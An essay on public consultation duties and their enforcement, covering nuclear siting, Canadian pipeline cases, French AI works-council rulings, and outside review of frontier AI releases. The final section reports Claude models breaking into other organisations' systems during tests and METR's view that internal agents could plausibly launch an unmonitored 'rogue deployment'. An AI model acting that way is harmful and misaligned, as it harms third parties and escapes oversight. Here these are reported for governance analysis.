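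Östhammar was unusually receptive, with many jobs in nuclear power. The industry had also promised the two finalists projects worth up to 2 billion kronor, most of it for the one that didn't get the repository. People in neighbouring municipalities had no vote, nor did anyone who will live above the waste in 10,000 years. The government's approval came 27 years after the vote in Storuman.

Overriding local objections isn't reliably faster, though. The US Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as a site for spent nuclear fuel in 1987 and overrode the state's formal objection in 2002, but the country still has no permanent repository for the fuel from its power stations.

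### Blocking useful projects

The strongest argument against more powerful consultation is that well-organised groups will use it to stop things that most people need. In *The Procedure Fetish* (2019), the American law professor Nicholas Bagley argued that the procedures lawyers keep adding to make government legitimate and protect it from industry often do the reverse. An agency that can't get anything done loses public trust, and companies with expensive lawyers are best placed to exploit each extra step. Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson brought a similar argument to a wide audience in *Abundance* (2025), blaming layers of review and lawsuits for America's difficulty in building homes, railways and clean energy.

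Good evidence supports parts of this. At the Massachusetts planning meetings, for example, most comments opposed new housing. The White House Council on Environmental Quality found that full impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average. The comment period on the draft had to last only 45 days, or about 3% of that time, so listening to people isn't what takes so long. Bagley's side reasonably replies that agencies spend years on the analysis because they fear a lawsuit over something they left out.

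Consultation can be empty for most of the people affected and still let a few of them obstruct a project. Suppose a city plans a tram line that would benefit 50,000 riders by €100 each, or €5 million in total, and cost 30 shopkeepers €10,000 each, or €300,000 in total. The riders send 3,000 postcards asking for later trams and get a form letter. The shopkeepers hire a lawyer, who finds that the city never answered their comment on parking. The delay from a lawsuit would cost the city €2 million, so the city moves the line a street away, which costs the riders €1 million in longer walks.

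The city responded to the threat of delay and had no reason to consider whose point was better. Abolishing the consultation would remove the shopkeepers' power to delay the project, but the riders would still get no answer. A better rule would require the city to give everyone a reasoned reply, and let a court stop the project only for a failure serious enough to have affected the decision. The riders would then get an answer to their request for later trams, and if the city failed to reply about parking, it would have to send a letter rather than delay the project for a year.

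The objection is also weaker outside the field it comes from. In the United States, courts can halt a building project, and neighbours know how to bring a case. Indian authorities almost never refused a project, and Amsterdam's benefit recipients could not delay Smart Check. Where nobody can stop a project, designers of a consultation duty should worry more that consultation will be empty than that it will be obstructive.

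### Deadlines and limited grounds

German rules on hiring and transfers already address, in several ways, the objection that a right to refuse consent lets people block projects. In companies with more than 20 employees, the employer needs the works council's consent for each new hire. The council has one week to refuse in writing with reasons, and silence counts as consent. It may refuse only on six listed grounds, such as a breach of the law or an unjustified disadvantage to other employees. The employer can then ask a court to overrule the refusal. In urgent cases, the employer can go ahead provisionally if it applies to the court within three days of an objection.

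Deadlines are the easiest of these to copy, but they can defeat the consultation. A week is enough to read a job applicant's file, but not to have an expert test a scoring system. Amsterdam gave its Participation Council four weeks, with one extension of up to four more, and ignored late advice. A duty holder that hands over 1,000 pages on the first day and the error rates on the last meets such a deadline but learns nothing from the consultation. The organiser should decide when the documents are complete and the consultation period can start.

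Limiting the grounds for objection keeps out objections that are really about something else, such as a wage dispute, but it can also keep out the best objection. In March 2022 the Participation Council had no evidence that Smart Check discriminated, because the city did not test the model for bias until May. Under a list of grounds like the German one, the Council would probably have lost in March. It could have won in May, when the test showed bias, if it had still been able to object. So a rule that limits the grounds should also let people demand a test, and reopen the question when the results arrive.

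The provisional start works better for a hire, which a court can undo, than for a camera system, where the company will already have spent the money and sent the fines. A small pilot is a fair compromise if the company hasn't committed to the rest of the system.

These choices are now politically disputed in Germany. Covington warns that conciliation often causes substantial delays to AI projects, though it gives no figures and writes for employers. The governing coalition wants companies to introduce AI more quickly without losing co-determination, and expects employers and unions to propose how. In September 2026 employers called for works councils' involvement to be limited in certain cases and sped up, according to dpa-AFX's *Arbeitgeber* (2026). The metalworkers' union replied that works councils protect employees' health and rights and that the law should strengthen them (Rhein-Zeitung's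 *IG Metall* (2026)). By December the two sides had a common position on AI's economic opportunities but not on co-determination, as *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026) reports. More than another joint paper, they need figures on how long conciliation over AI takes and how often it changes a system.

The bus company's city can choose different rows of the table for different groups. It could require the company to publish a reply to every distinct point, and to give written reasons if it rejects the advice of the disabled passengers' group. The drivers, whom the cameras film all day, could have co-determination over any use of the images to judge their work, with an arbitrator who must settle disputes within two months. The city council could vote on the whole system before the company signs. Nobody would need a veto, because the company can remove the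 cameras later, whereas a nuclear waste repository is much harder to undo.

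## Enforcing the duty through courts and regulators

A strict rule changes little unless somebody checks compliance. A court or regulator can ask three questions about a consultation. For the bus company, the answers would differ because it signed its contract two weeks before it published a draft.

| Question | What the reviewer examines | Result for the bus company |
|---|---|---|
| Did a consultation take place? | Notices, dates, minutes | Pass: six weeks and 86 submissions |
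| Was it adequate? | Whether the decision was open, what people knew, what happened to their points | Fail on the number of buses, which the contract had fixed |
| Was the decision reasonable? | The stated reasons and the evidence for them | Probably a pass, since cameras are a defensible way to reduce unpaid travel |

A reviewer who asks only the first question rewards token consultation, which passes as easily as real consultation and costs far less. A reviewer can catch absurd decisions by asking the third question, but a company can make a reasonable decision without listening to anyone. Only the second question is about the consultation itself, and a reviewer needs a test of adequacy to answer it.

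### The English test

English courts use four requirements, known as the Gunning principles after a case about the London borough of Brent. According to LAG's *R (Moseley) v Haringey LBC*, a case report from a legal publisher, the judge quashed Brent's decision to close two schools because of the way it had consulted, particularly with parents. The requirements came from the parents' side of the argument. Clayton (2015), in *Fairness, Consultation, and the Supreme Court*, credits them to the barrister Stephen Sedley and lists the higher courts that later approved them. A public authority must:

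1. consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage;
2. give enough reasons for people to consider the proposals and respond intelligently;
3. allow adequate time for this;
4. conscientiously take the responses into account when it decides.

Together these four requirements come close to defining substantive consultation. A claimant can prove a breach of the first three from documents, such as a contract with an early date. A breach of the fourth is harder to prove because the judge has to infer what officials were thinking. The passengers' group would therefore do better to produce the bus company's contract than to argue that its managers had closed minds.

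The UK Supreme Court adopted the four requirements in 2014, in a case about another London borough, Haringey. The government had cut funding to help poor households with council tax, and Haringey proposed to pass the cut on to them. Its consultation document did not mention that the council could instead raise the tax, cut services or use its reserves. UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2014) explains that fairness required the council to refer briefly to the alternatives and say why it had rejected them. The UK Supreme Court's *Press summary* adds that the same standards apply whether the duty to consult comes from a statute or from judge-made law.

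The claimant gained very little from winning. The court held that ordering a new consultation would be disproportionate, and by then the scheme had been running for about 18 months. A duty holder that can keep a case going for long enough may therefore keep its decision even if it loses. New Law Journal's *Natural justice* (2014) discusses the remedy in this case.

The Gunning principles bind only public authorities, so a private bus company could ignore them unless the city wrote them into its own rules. That would take four lines, and the city could then draw on 40 years of case law on what they mean.

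### The Canadian test

Canada's duty to consult Indigenous peoples is stronger because it comes from the constitution, which protects their rights. It arises when the government knows, or should know, that its plans might harm an Indigenous right. The Federal Court of Appeal (2018) set out the rules in *Tsleil-Waututh Nation v Canada*, a case about an oil pipeline. If the claim is weak or the harm minor, the government may only have to give notice, share information and discuss any objections. If the claim is strong and the harm serious, it owes "deep" consultation, which can include a formal role in the process and written reasons.

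The group does not get a veto at either end of the scale, but the government must be prepared to change its plans in response to what it hears. Consultation that rules out any change from the start is "meaningless". The duty protects only Indigenous peoples, so the city of Vancouver, which also challenged the pipeline, could not rely on it.

The Supreme Court of Canada's *Clyde River (Hamlet) v. Petroleum Geo-Services Inc* (2017) is a fairly simple example of a breach. Companies looking for oil and gas wanted to send sound waves through the sea off Nunavut, in the Arctic, where the Inuit of Clyde River have a treaty right to hunt marine mammals. At meetings in spring 2013, the companies could not answer basic questions about the effect on the animals. Months later they replied with a 3,926-page document. Internet connections in Nunavut are slow and expensive, and the former mayor could not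 download it. The companies had translated only a fraction of it into Inuktitut.

The regulator, the National Energy Board, approved the testing without holding an oral hearing or funding Inuit participation. The companies' concessions included equipment to detect animals near the ship, which Canadian standards already required. The Supreme Court called the long reply a "document dump" and quashed the approval. On the same day, in *Chippewas of the Thames*, it upheld the Board's approval of a pipeline project. The Indigenous group in that case had received funding, presented evidence and made a final argument at a hearing.

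A judge can see most of these failures from the file. The Trans Mountain pipeline in the Tsleil-Waututh case is more instructive because the file looked good.

### Trans Mountain: the first consultation

In 2013 the Trans Mountain company applied to lay about 987 kilometres of new pipe between Edmonton and the coast near Vancouver. The project would nearly triple the capacity of its pipeline system, to 890,000 barrels a day, and increase the number of tankers loading at its terminal from about five a month to 34. The National Energy Board recommended approval in May 2016, and the federal cabinet approved the project on 29 November. The court quashed that approval on 30 August 2018.

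One reason was that the Board had left the tankers out of its definition of the project. This allowed it to conclude that the project was unlikely to do significant environmental harm, even though it had found that the tankers probably would harm an endangered population of killer whales.

The other reason was the consultation, although the court accepted that officials had acted in good faith and designed a reasonable process. They had given early notice, offered the groups money to take part, extended the timetable by four months and answered requests for information. Their report to cabinet had a separate appendix for each group. The consultation failed in its last stage, from February to November 2016, when the groups first had a chance to discuss the substance directly with the government.

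Officials mostly used the meetings to take notes. Coldwater, a First Nation in British Columbia, feared that a pipeline leak would reach the aquifer that supplies its drinking water, and preferred a route further west. On 7 October 2016, officials acknowledged that nobody had fully explored the aquifer. They said the government would not analyse other routes itself but would pass Coldwater's concerns to the decision makers. Coldwater asked what the point of consultation was if it produced only a summary report for cabinet.

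Officials also treated the Board's findings as settled. The Tsleil-Waututh, whose main community faces the terminal across an inlet, had hired experts who disagreed with the Board about how likely an oil spill was. According to the nation's director of lands, officials at a meeting on 27 October could not say whether they agreed with those experts, because they hadn't brought their own risk specialists. They then said they would rely on the Board's report.

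Third, they wrongly believed that the law barred cabinet from adding conditions to those the Board had recommended, so they had little to offer a group that asked for a new one.

The timing made this worse. Only two weeks before the groups' final responses were due, the government told them that it did not expect a high level of impact on their rights. Another nation, the SSN, had proposed a tax on projects in its territory. On 28 November, the day before cabinet approved the pipeline, officials wrote to say that they had added the proposal to an appendix.

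Most of the evidence came from the government's own minutes, which officials had sent to each group for correction. The minutes were accurate, and they showed that officials recorded nearly everything but answered very little. The court said the meetings had needed "someone with the confidence of Cabinet" who could discuss possible changes and flaws in the Board's work. It also thought that if officials with that authority had started as soon as the Board reported, they could well have finished by the 19 December 2016 deadline. Instead, the government lost 21 months and then had to repeat the last stage.

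### Trans Mountain: the repeat

The government did not appeal. It appointed Frank Iacobucci, a retired Supreme Court judge, to oversee a new round of consultation, according to vLex, a legal research service. Senior officials now led the teams, which had a clear mandate to agree to changes. On 18 June 2019 cabinet approved the pipeline again, with amended conditions.

Coldwater got several of these changes. The company had to finish a study of the aquifer by the end of the year and examine whether the western route was feasible. The regulator also confirmed that the company would have to prove its route was the best one. In 2016 Coldwater had understood that it would have to prove another route was better, so it had good reason to regard the later route hearing as useless.

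Four Indigenous applicants still went back to court, and the Federal Court of Appeal (2020) rejected their case. It asked whether cabinet could reasonably conclude that the new round of consultation had corrected the flaws found in 2018, a narrower question than the applicants wanted. The judges held that the law requires reasonable efforts, not perfection, and that each group would in practice have a veto if the government had to satisfy every objection.

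They also gave weight to the fact that, of the 129 groups invited, more than 120 supported the project or did not oppose it, and 43 had signed benefit agreements with the company. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a group that has no money for lawyers or sees no hope of winning may stay silent.

The ruling is least convincing on Coldwater's change of position. Once the western route became a realistic option, Coldwater raised concerns about its river crossings, and in June 2019 it wrote that there might be no safe route through its valley. The judges took this as a demand for a veto. But the aquifer study was not due until six months after the approval, so Coldwater may not have known whether any route was safe.

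The repeat consultation seems to have been substantive about the pipeline's route and conditions. There is much less evidence that the government, which had bought the pipeline in 2018, might have dropped it. The judges found no evidence that the government's ownership had influenced cabinet's decision.

### Longer documents or more listening?

Critics say consultation lawsuits make agencies write longer documents without making them listen. Trans Mountain is a rough test of this, because the same court had quashed the approval of another pipeline, Northern Gateway, in June 2016. In that case, *Gitxaala Nation v Canada*, officials had ignored requests for more time, left questions unanswered, given cabinet inaccurate information and acted mainly as note-takers.

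In the Trans Mountain consultation, the government fixed most of the time and paperwork problems. It let the groups comment on two drafts of its report and told them how strong it thought their legal claims were. But its representatives' role as note-takers stayed largely the same. OKT Law's *Tsleil-Waututh and TransMountain* (2018), a commentary by a Canadian law firm, calls this approach and the earlier one "essentially the same". That is a little harsh, because the last stage of the Trans Mountain consultation was already under way when the first ruling came, but the critics are largely right about what the first lawsuit achieved.

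They are wrong about the second, because after the 2018 ruling officials got the authority to negotiate and the conditions changed. Litigation eventually led officials to listen more, but only after the court had quashed two approvals. It is also impossible to tell from one project how much of the improvement was due to the court, since the government by then owned the pipeline and had its own reasons to settle objections.

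The 2020 ruling may push officials back towards paperwork. The judges relied heavily on cabinet's own explanatory note, so governments may put more effort into writing such notes than into meeting with the groups. A criticism published on Indigenous Watchdog, a site that monitors Canada's treatment of Indigenous peoples, is that the ruling reduced the duty to "a procedural duty to provide reasons". However, the judges did examine the groups' specific objections, and they said they would have reached the same result under a stricter standard.

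Fear of lawsuits has probably helped make American environmental statements much longer than federal rules intended, though large projects are also complicated. Rules from 1978 said that the main text should normally take fewer than 150 pages. The White House Council on Environmental Quality found that final statements issued between 2013 and 2018 averaged 661 pages, not counting appendices.

The US Supreme Court tried to reduce that fear in May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry oil out of a remote part of Utah. The federal agency responsible had written a statement of more than 3,600 pages, but a lower court faulted the agency for not fully studying the effects of the extra drilling and refining the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed that decision and told judges to give agencies substantial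 deference on what to study and in how much detail.

The Canadian judges had quashed an approval over a similar omission, though the tankers were more closely tied to the pipeline than the distant refineries were to the railway. The American ruling wasn't about consultation, but it affects consultation in two ways.

An agency with less to fear from a judge can write a shorter statement. This saves time and money, but it doesn't give the agency a reason to listen, since it can ignore residents in a 150-page statement as easily as in a 661-page one. If courts become less likely to reject any statement, agencies also have less incentive to consult well.

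The second is about remedies. The Supreme Court said that a flawed statement does not necessarily require a judge to cancel the approval, at least without reason to believe that the agency might have refused the project had it done the work properly. That is sensible for a minor gap in a long document. But public comments mostly change a project's details, such as the height of a noise barrier, and rarely lead an agency to refuse it, so a judge who applied this test to consultation would treat most failures to listen as harmless. It would be fairer to ask whether proper consultation could have changed anything that mattered to the people affected.

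### French works councils and AI

French employers must consult their works council before they introduce important new technology. The council gives an opinion, which the employer can reject, so the requirement is weaker than German co-determination. But French judges can stop a project quickly through urgent proceedings, and since 2025 several have done so with AI projects.

The court in Nanterre, near Paris, issued the first of these orders on 14 February 2025. The employer, part of the insurer MetLife, had presented a plan for several AI applications to its works council in January 2024. According to the French employment law journal Semaine sociale Lamy (2025), the council asked several times for a formal consultation and then sued. Management opened a consultation only after that, and argued that the tools were still being tested.

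The judge found that employees had been using some of the tools for several months, so the project had gone beyond an experiment and counted as a first implementation (*Intelligence artificielle*, a commentary by the law firm CMS). The judge suspended the tools until the consultation was over. Ogletree, another law firm, reports that the company also had to pay a fine.

This closes a common loophole, because a company could otherwise call its software a pilot until everyone depended on it. But the ruling leaves some doubt about whether short tests require consultation. According to an article on Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' articles, the court seems to require consultation only after the first concrete experiments.

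Other courts then had to decide which AI projects count.

| Court and date | Project | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Créteil, 15 July 2025 | Generative AI at two trade press companies | Suspended until consultation |
| Nanterre, 29 January 2026 | A project at the technology company CS Group | Consultation ordered |
| Paris, 10 February 2026 | Microsoft's Copilot 365 assistant | No consultation needed |

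CMS's *L'IA suspendue* reports that the judge in the Créteil case relied expressly on the introduction of new technology, the first time a French court had done so for AI. SNJ's *Le tribunal dit stop au déploiement de l'Intelligence artificielle générative*, a statement by journalists' unions, quotes the court's view that using generative AI in the press could affect employees' working conditions. The heading of the Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre's *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 29 janvier 2026* (2026) shows that the works council brought the Nanterre case too.

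The Paris court reached the opposite conclusion less than two weeks later. CMS's *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important* describes the software as a chat assistant that can help employees with some of their tasks, and reports that the court did not consider it an important project. A general assistant may well change a job less than software that writes articles, but assistants are gaining abilities. One that only summarises emails this year may do a large part of someone's job next year, without a new purchase to prompt a consultation.

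Lower courts issued all these rulings in urgent proceedings, so a higher court could still disagree. CMS's later commentary, *Déploiement de l'IA*, finds some of the reasoning legally questionable but warns employers that a judge may suspend their projects.

The French judges usefully insist that consultation take place before software is in real use, and suspending the software is a strong remedy. But the orders require only that consultation take place, so the suspension ends when the consultation does. An employer that holds the meetings, receives a hostile opinion and changes nothing can then switch the tools back on. Consulting first is usually a small burden compared with a suspension. According to Mondaq, it could cause a delay of one or two months if the works council brings in an expert.

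### Privacy regulators and missing assessments

Privacy regulators often get no further than asking whether the organisation made an assessment at all. In March 2023 Chelmer Valley High School, an English school with about 1,200 pupils aged 11 to 18, began using facial recognition for canteen payments. It did not complete a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) until November. It also assumed that pupils consented unless their parents had opted out, although most pupils were old enough to decide for themselves.

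The ICO's *Reprimand* notes that the school did not consult parents or pupils before it began, but the only breach it formally lists is the missing DPIA. None of its five voluntary recommendations is to ask parents or pupils for their views. One is to involve the school's data protection officer earlier and record the officer's advice.

This may be because the words "where appropriate" in the law make a failure to consult much harder to prove than a missing DPIA. The regulator could still have recommended consultation without finding a breach. Pupils would have been well placed to say whether they felt free to refuse a face scan in a lunch queue.

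The ICO reprimanded the school on 22 July 2024, 16 months after the cameras went into use (*Chelmer Valley High School*, 2024). The school had stopped assuming consent in November 2023, about two months before its data protection officer contacted the regulator, so the reprimand did not cause that change. It is more likely to influence other schools, which would learn from it that they need a DPIA and their data protection officer's advice, but could reasonably conclude that asking pupils is optional.

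Kenyan courts have used much stronger remedies for the same failure. In October 2021 the High Court quashed the government's decision to roll out Huduma cards, part of the Huduma Namba national digital identity scheme, because the government had not first carried out a DPIA. It ordered the government to carry one out. In May 2025 the same court found that Worldcoin, which had given Kenyans cryptocurrency in exchange for scans of their irises, had collected the data without an adequate DPIA or valid consent. It ordered Worldcoin to delete the data within seven days.

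Kenyan companies now have good reason to complete a data protection impact assessment before they collect data. But neither ruling sets a test for how well a company must consult the people whose data it wants, so a company could comply by writing the assessment without consulting them.

### Comparing remedies

The remedy matters as much as the question the court or regulator asks. The five main remedies differ in the burden they place on the duty holder and in whether they reopen the decision.

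| Remedy | Example | Does it reopen the decision? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reprimand | Chelmer Valley | No | Cheaper than consulting well |
| Fine | MetLife, alongside the suspension | No | A rich company can treat it as a fee |
| Order to repeat the consultation | Trans Mountain, after the approval fell | Only if the options are still available | The duty holder may go through the motions again |
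| Suspension | Créteil | For a while | Usually ends when the meetings do |
| Annulment | Clyde River, Huduma cards | Yes | Slow, and expensive for people who did nothing wrong |

Suspension works best early on, before money and habits make a system hard to change, but it has to last long enough to matter. If the bus company's cameras bring in €80,000 a month, a two-month suspension costs it €160,000. In the earlier cost model, consulting properly costs an extra €580,000, so the company would still choose token consultation even if a court caught it every time. The suspension would have to last more than seven months to change that. An order that lasts until the company has consulted adequately is therefore much stronger than one that lasts until it has held any consultation at all, because the company can't end it with a quick meeting.

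Annulment is the most powerful remedy, and judges should use it carefully. It can hurt workers, customers and suppliers who had no part in the failure, and it gives anyone who wants delay a reason to search for mistakes. Judges who have no milder remedy may also hesitate to find a breach. A court that can order the duty holder to repeat only the faulty part of the consultation, as the Canadian court did in 2018, avoids many of these problems.

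A repeat has its own problem, which is that the duty holder has usually spent more money by then. If the court ordered the bus company to consult again about the number of buses, the company could reply that its contract already covers all 400. The city could deal with this by adding a paragraph to its rules:

> 7. If an operator breaches this duty, the regulator must suspend the affected part of the system until the operator has consulted again, adequately and with every earlier option open. The operator may not give the cost of leaving a contract it signed too early as a reason for rejecting an option.

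The company would then have to bear the cost of its haste, so it would probably ask suppliers for a right to cancel. That would also keep more options open for the next consultation.

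## How outsiders influence frontier AI releases today

A court can enforce a consultation duty only where one exists, and developers of frontier models have hardly any. None of the main rules on frontier AI requires a developer to ask the people affected by a release what they think of it. So a developer that asks nobody, like a Canadian department that never speaks to benefit claimants, hasn't broken a rule.

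Outsiders have some influence, mostly because developers invite them in. External evaluators test models or review developers' safety claims. Government institutes test new models before release, advisers comment on products, and members of the public answer questions about how a chatbot should behave.

### How a developer decides

Before a developer releases a model, its staff test whether the model can do dangerous things, such as help someone make a biological weapon, and whether the safeguards work. Managers then decide whether to release it, to whom and with what restrictions. Many developers describe this process in a frontier safety framework, a published policy on how they assess and limit severe risks.

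*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes how several companies decide whether to release a model. At OpenAI, staff send one report on the model's abilities and another on its safeguards to an internal Safety Advisory Group. The group makes recommendations, but the company's leaders make the final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk, and can do so without the group. A board committee can review their decisions, and the board can reverse them. At Anthropic, under its 2025 policy, the chief executive and the "responsible scaling officer" decided, and shared their decisions with the board and a separate oversight trust. Neither company gave a vote to anyone outside its own governing bodies.

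Public release is also late to consult. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that a company can already be using a model to help build its successor while the public knows only the previous one. People outside the company can also be harmed before a release. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests, because a faulty set-up had connected the models to the internet. One case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so a consultation just before that model's release would have come too late for the owner of the system.

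| Who | When they usually come in | What they see | Must the company reply? | Can they stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External evaluators | Before a release, or months after it | Models, reports or internal data, as the company agrees | No | No |
| UK and US government testers | Before a release | The model, if the company provides it | No | Not under the present voluntary arrangements |
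| Invited advisers | During product development | What the company shows them | No | No |
| The public | Between releases | Sample questions and answers | No | No |

### What the frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. One criterion was whether the company consults the public, or seeks guidance from regulators, when it sets the maximum risk it will accept.

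| Company | Overall score | Use of external auditors | Public consultation on acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 75% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 50% | 0% |
| G42 | 24% | 90% | 0% |
| Meta | 21% | 10% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 10% | 0% |
| Amazon | 18% | 50% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 10% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 0% |
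| Naver | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 25% | 0% |

Even Google DeepMind earned its 10% by mentioning "relevant high-quality research" and information from industry forums, neither of which is really consultation. On this evidence, no framework commits its company to asking the public how much risk is acceptable.

Consultation also barely affects a company's overall score. The criterion is worth half of a category that makes up 20% of a larger one, which in turn makes up 35% of a quarter of the total:

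0.50 × 0.20 × 0.35 × 0.25 = 0.875%

A company that ran a perfect public consultation would therefore add less than one percentage point to its score in the ranking. Setting up a risk committee of senior managers would add more.

The scores measure what companies have written down, so a company with good private habits and a short document scores badly. Written commitments still matter to outsiders, who can't hold a company to a private habit. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates that came third.

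All 12 companies scored 0% on promising to let external evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. Anthropic's commitment to a roughly annual outside review covered whether it had followed its procedures, but not whether those procedures had kept the risk low.

Some commitments have weakened. In its February 2025 draft framework, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. In the August version, it said only that it "may" give outside testers unredacted copies of its publications. Google DeepMind's framework once named three internal councils that could be involved in decisions, and now refers to an "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues scored versions that already included these changes.

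Anthropic's 34% score is for a policy it has since replaced. The new version, released in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause on its own if its safeguards fell short. Unlike xAI and Google DeepMind, Anthropic published a long explanation of its changes. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists further changes to its danger thresholds and to how it redacts and reviews such reports.

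### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, shows how much an external evaluator can achieve without formal power. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. For a risk study described in its *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents inside such companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment" that would run without people's knowledge.

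METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are a better test of influence because they can be compared with what the company did next. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found that the report did not support it. For instance, Anthropic's summary of a staff survey counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion partly because its own tests suggested that the model couldn't do such research.

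METR then expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the two had discussed. The revisions would have improved the report, but they couldn't have affected the release of Claude Opus 4.6, which was already out. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also notes that the report relied heavily on private evidence, and that METR had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

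Two more rounds of review followed Anthropic's August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the risk that models would act against the intentions of their users or developer. In November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, along with a review of the report's section on that subject.

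| | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The internal version of the risk report, and nothing else | The internal report, data on unreleased models and about 15 staff interviews |
| Anthropic's control | It could redact the review or veto publication | It could redact non-public information |
| What it redacted | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
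| Where METR agreed | The risk was probably low | The risk from the July models was low |
| Where METR disagreed | The report was far from adequate to rule out misalignment | Anthropic may already have crossed its early-warning threshold |

Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good. That is less reassuring than the company's conclusion alone, since abilities are growing. Examples missing from the public report also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have used its veto to keep this from readers, but it allowed publication, and METR made only small changes after Anthropic's comments.

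The November work was much larger. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on it for just over 11 weeks. The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal measurements from training, but didn't ask for or get access to the models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them.

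This estimate mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for AI speeding up research. Anthropic told the public in August that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's private report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the real figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by mid-July.

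Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the key evidence because the material could help other developers go faster. METR had secured the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, and it could share its main conclusions freely. The public has to take those conclusions on trust, as it would those of a cleared representative.

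METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment and published findings that the company probably didn't like, which is some reason to trust it. But Anthropic supplied the computing credits for the work, and METR's research depends on access that developers can withdraw, so its position is similar to that of a passengers' group with one large funder.

Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, replied publicly that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. METR may have influenced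 the decision, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did.

The reviews also came too late to change the release of any model already in use. They covered models that Anthropic had by mid-July, and METR published them about 14 and 16 weeks later. They could still improve the next risk report or the next decision.

METR's clearest effect came from a request for documents. In August, while assembling transcripts of its security tests for METR, Anthropic noticed a set that its earlier search had missed and found the fourth break-in there. It did so because METR was about to read the files, so METR didn't have to discover the incident or argue about it. Anthropic then widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to 481 million and found no other cases as serious.

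### Governments as testers

The UK's AI Security Institute, founded by the government in November 2023, tests frontier models before release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way. Developers can still fix flaws at that stage, so the institute's findings arrive at a far more useful time than METR's reviews did.

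But the AI Security Institute can't compel a company to share a model. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days, but even a delay that short could remove most of the time for testing just before a launch. The institute doesn't seem to want stronger powers either. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute is not trying to impose requirements on developers and would rather help them agree on good practice.

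The American reviews rest on Executive Order 14409, from June 2026. National security officials set a secret standard for a model's hacking ability. If a participating developer's model meets it, the government asks for up to 30 days' access before "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, get the model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order because the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. There are also no public criteria for choosing the trusted partners.

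The Federation wants federally funded research centres to check the assessments, since those centres don't depend on developers for money. That would make errors easier to catch, but it would not involve the people affected. The order also covers only one kind of danger. A model that makes teenagers dependent on it but is poor at hacking wouldn't qualify for the review.

Government testers represent the public in a broad sense, because they answer to elected politicians. But an engineer at a security agency can't decide what risk a hospital patient should bear, just as the bus company's engineer can't decide how many wrongful fines are tolerable. The secrecy also prevents patients from saying what they think.

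### Asking the public and invited advisers

Developers have asked the public about a different matter, how their models should behave. OpenAI's main exercise concerned its Model Spec, which describes the behaviour it wants from its models. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people in various countries to compare possible answers to sensitive questions, then checked whether their preferences matched the Model Spec.

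Participants mostly agreed with OpenAI. Where they didn't, the company drafted changes, adopted some and explained why it had rejected or postponed others. For example, it decided not to let its models write political messages tailored to particular people, because of the risk of mass persuasion. A duty to respond would require something close to this, though OpenAI did it voluntarily. OpenAI also chose the questions, so participants could correct it only on subjects it had thought to raise.

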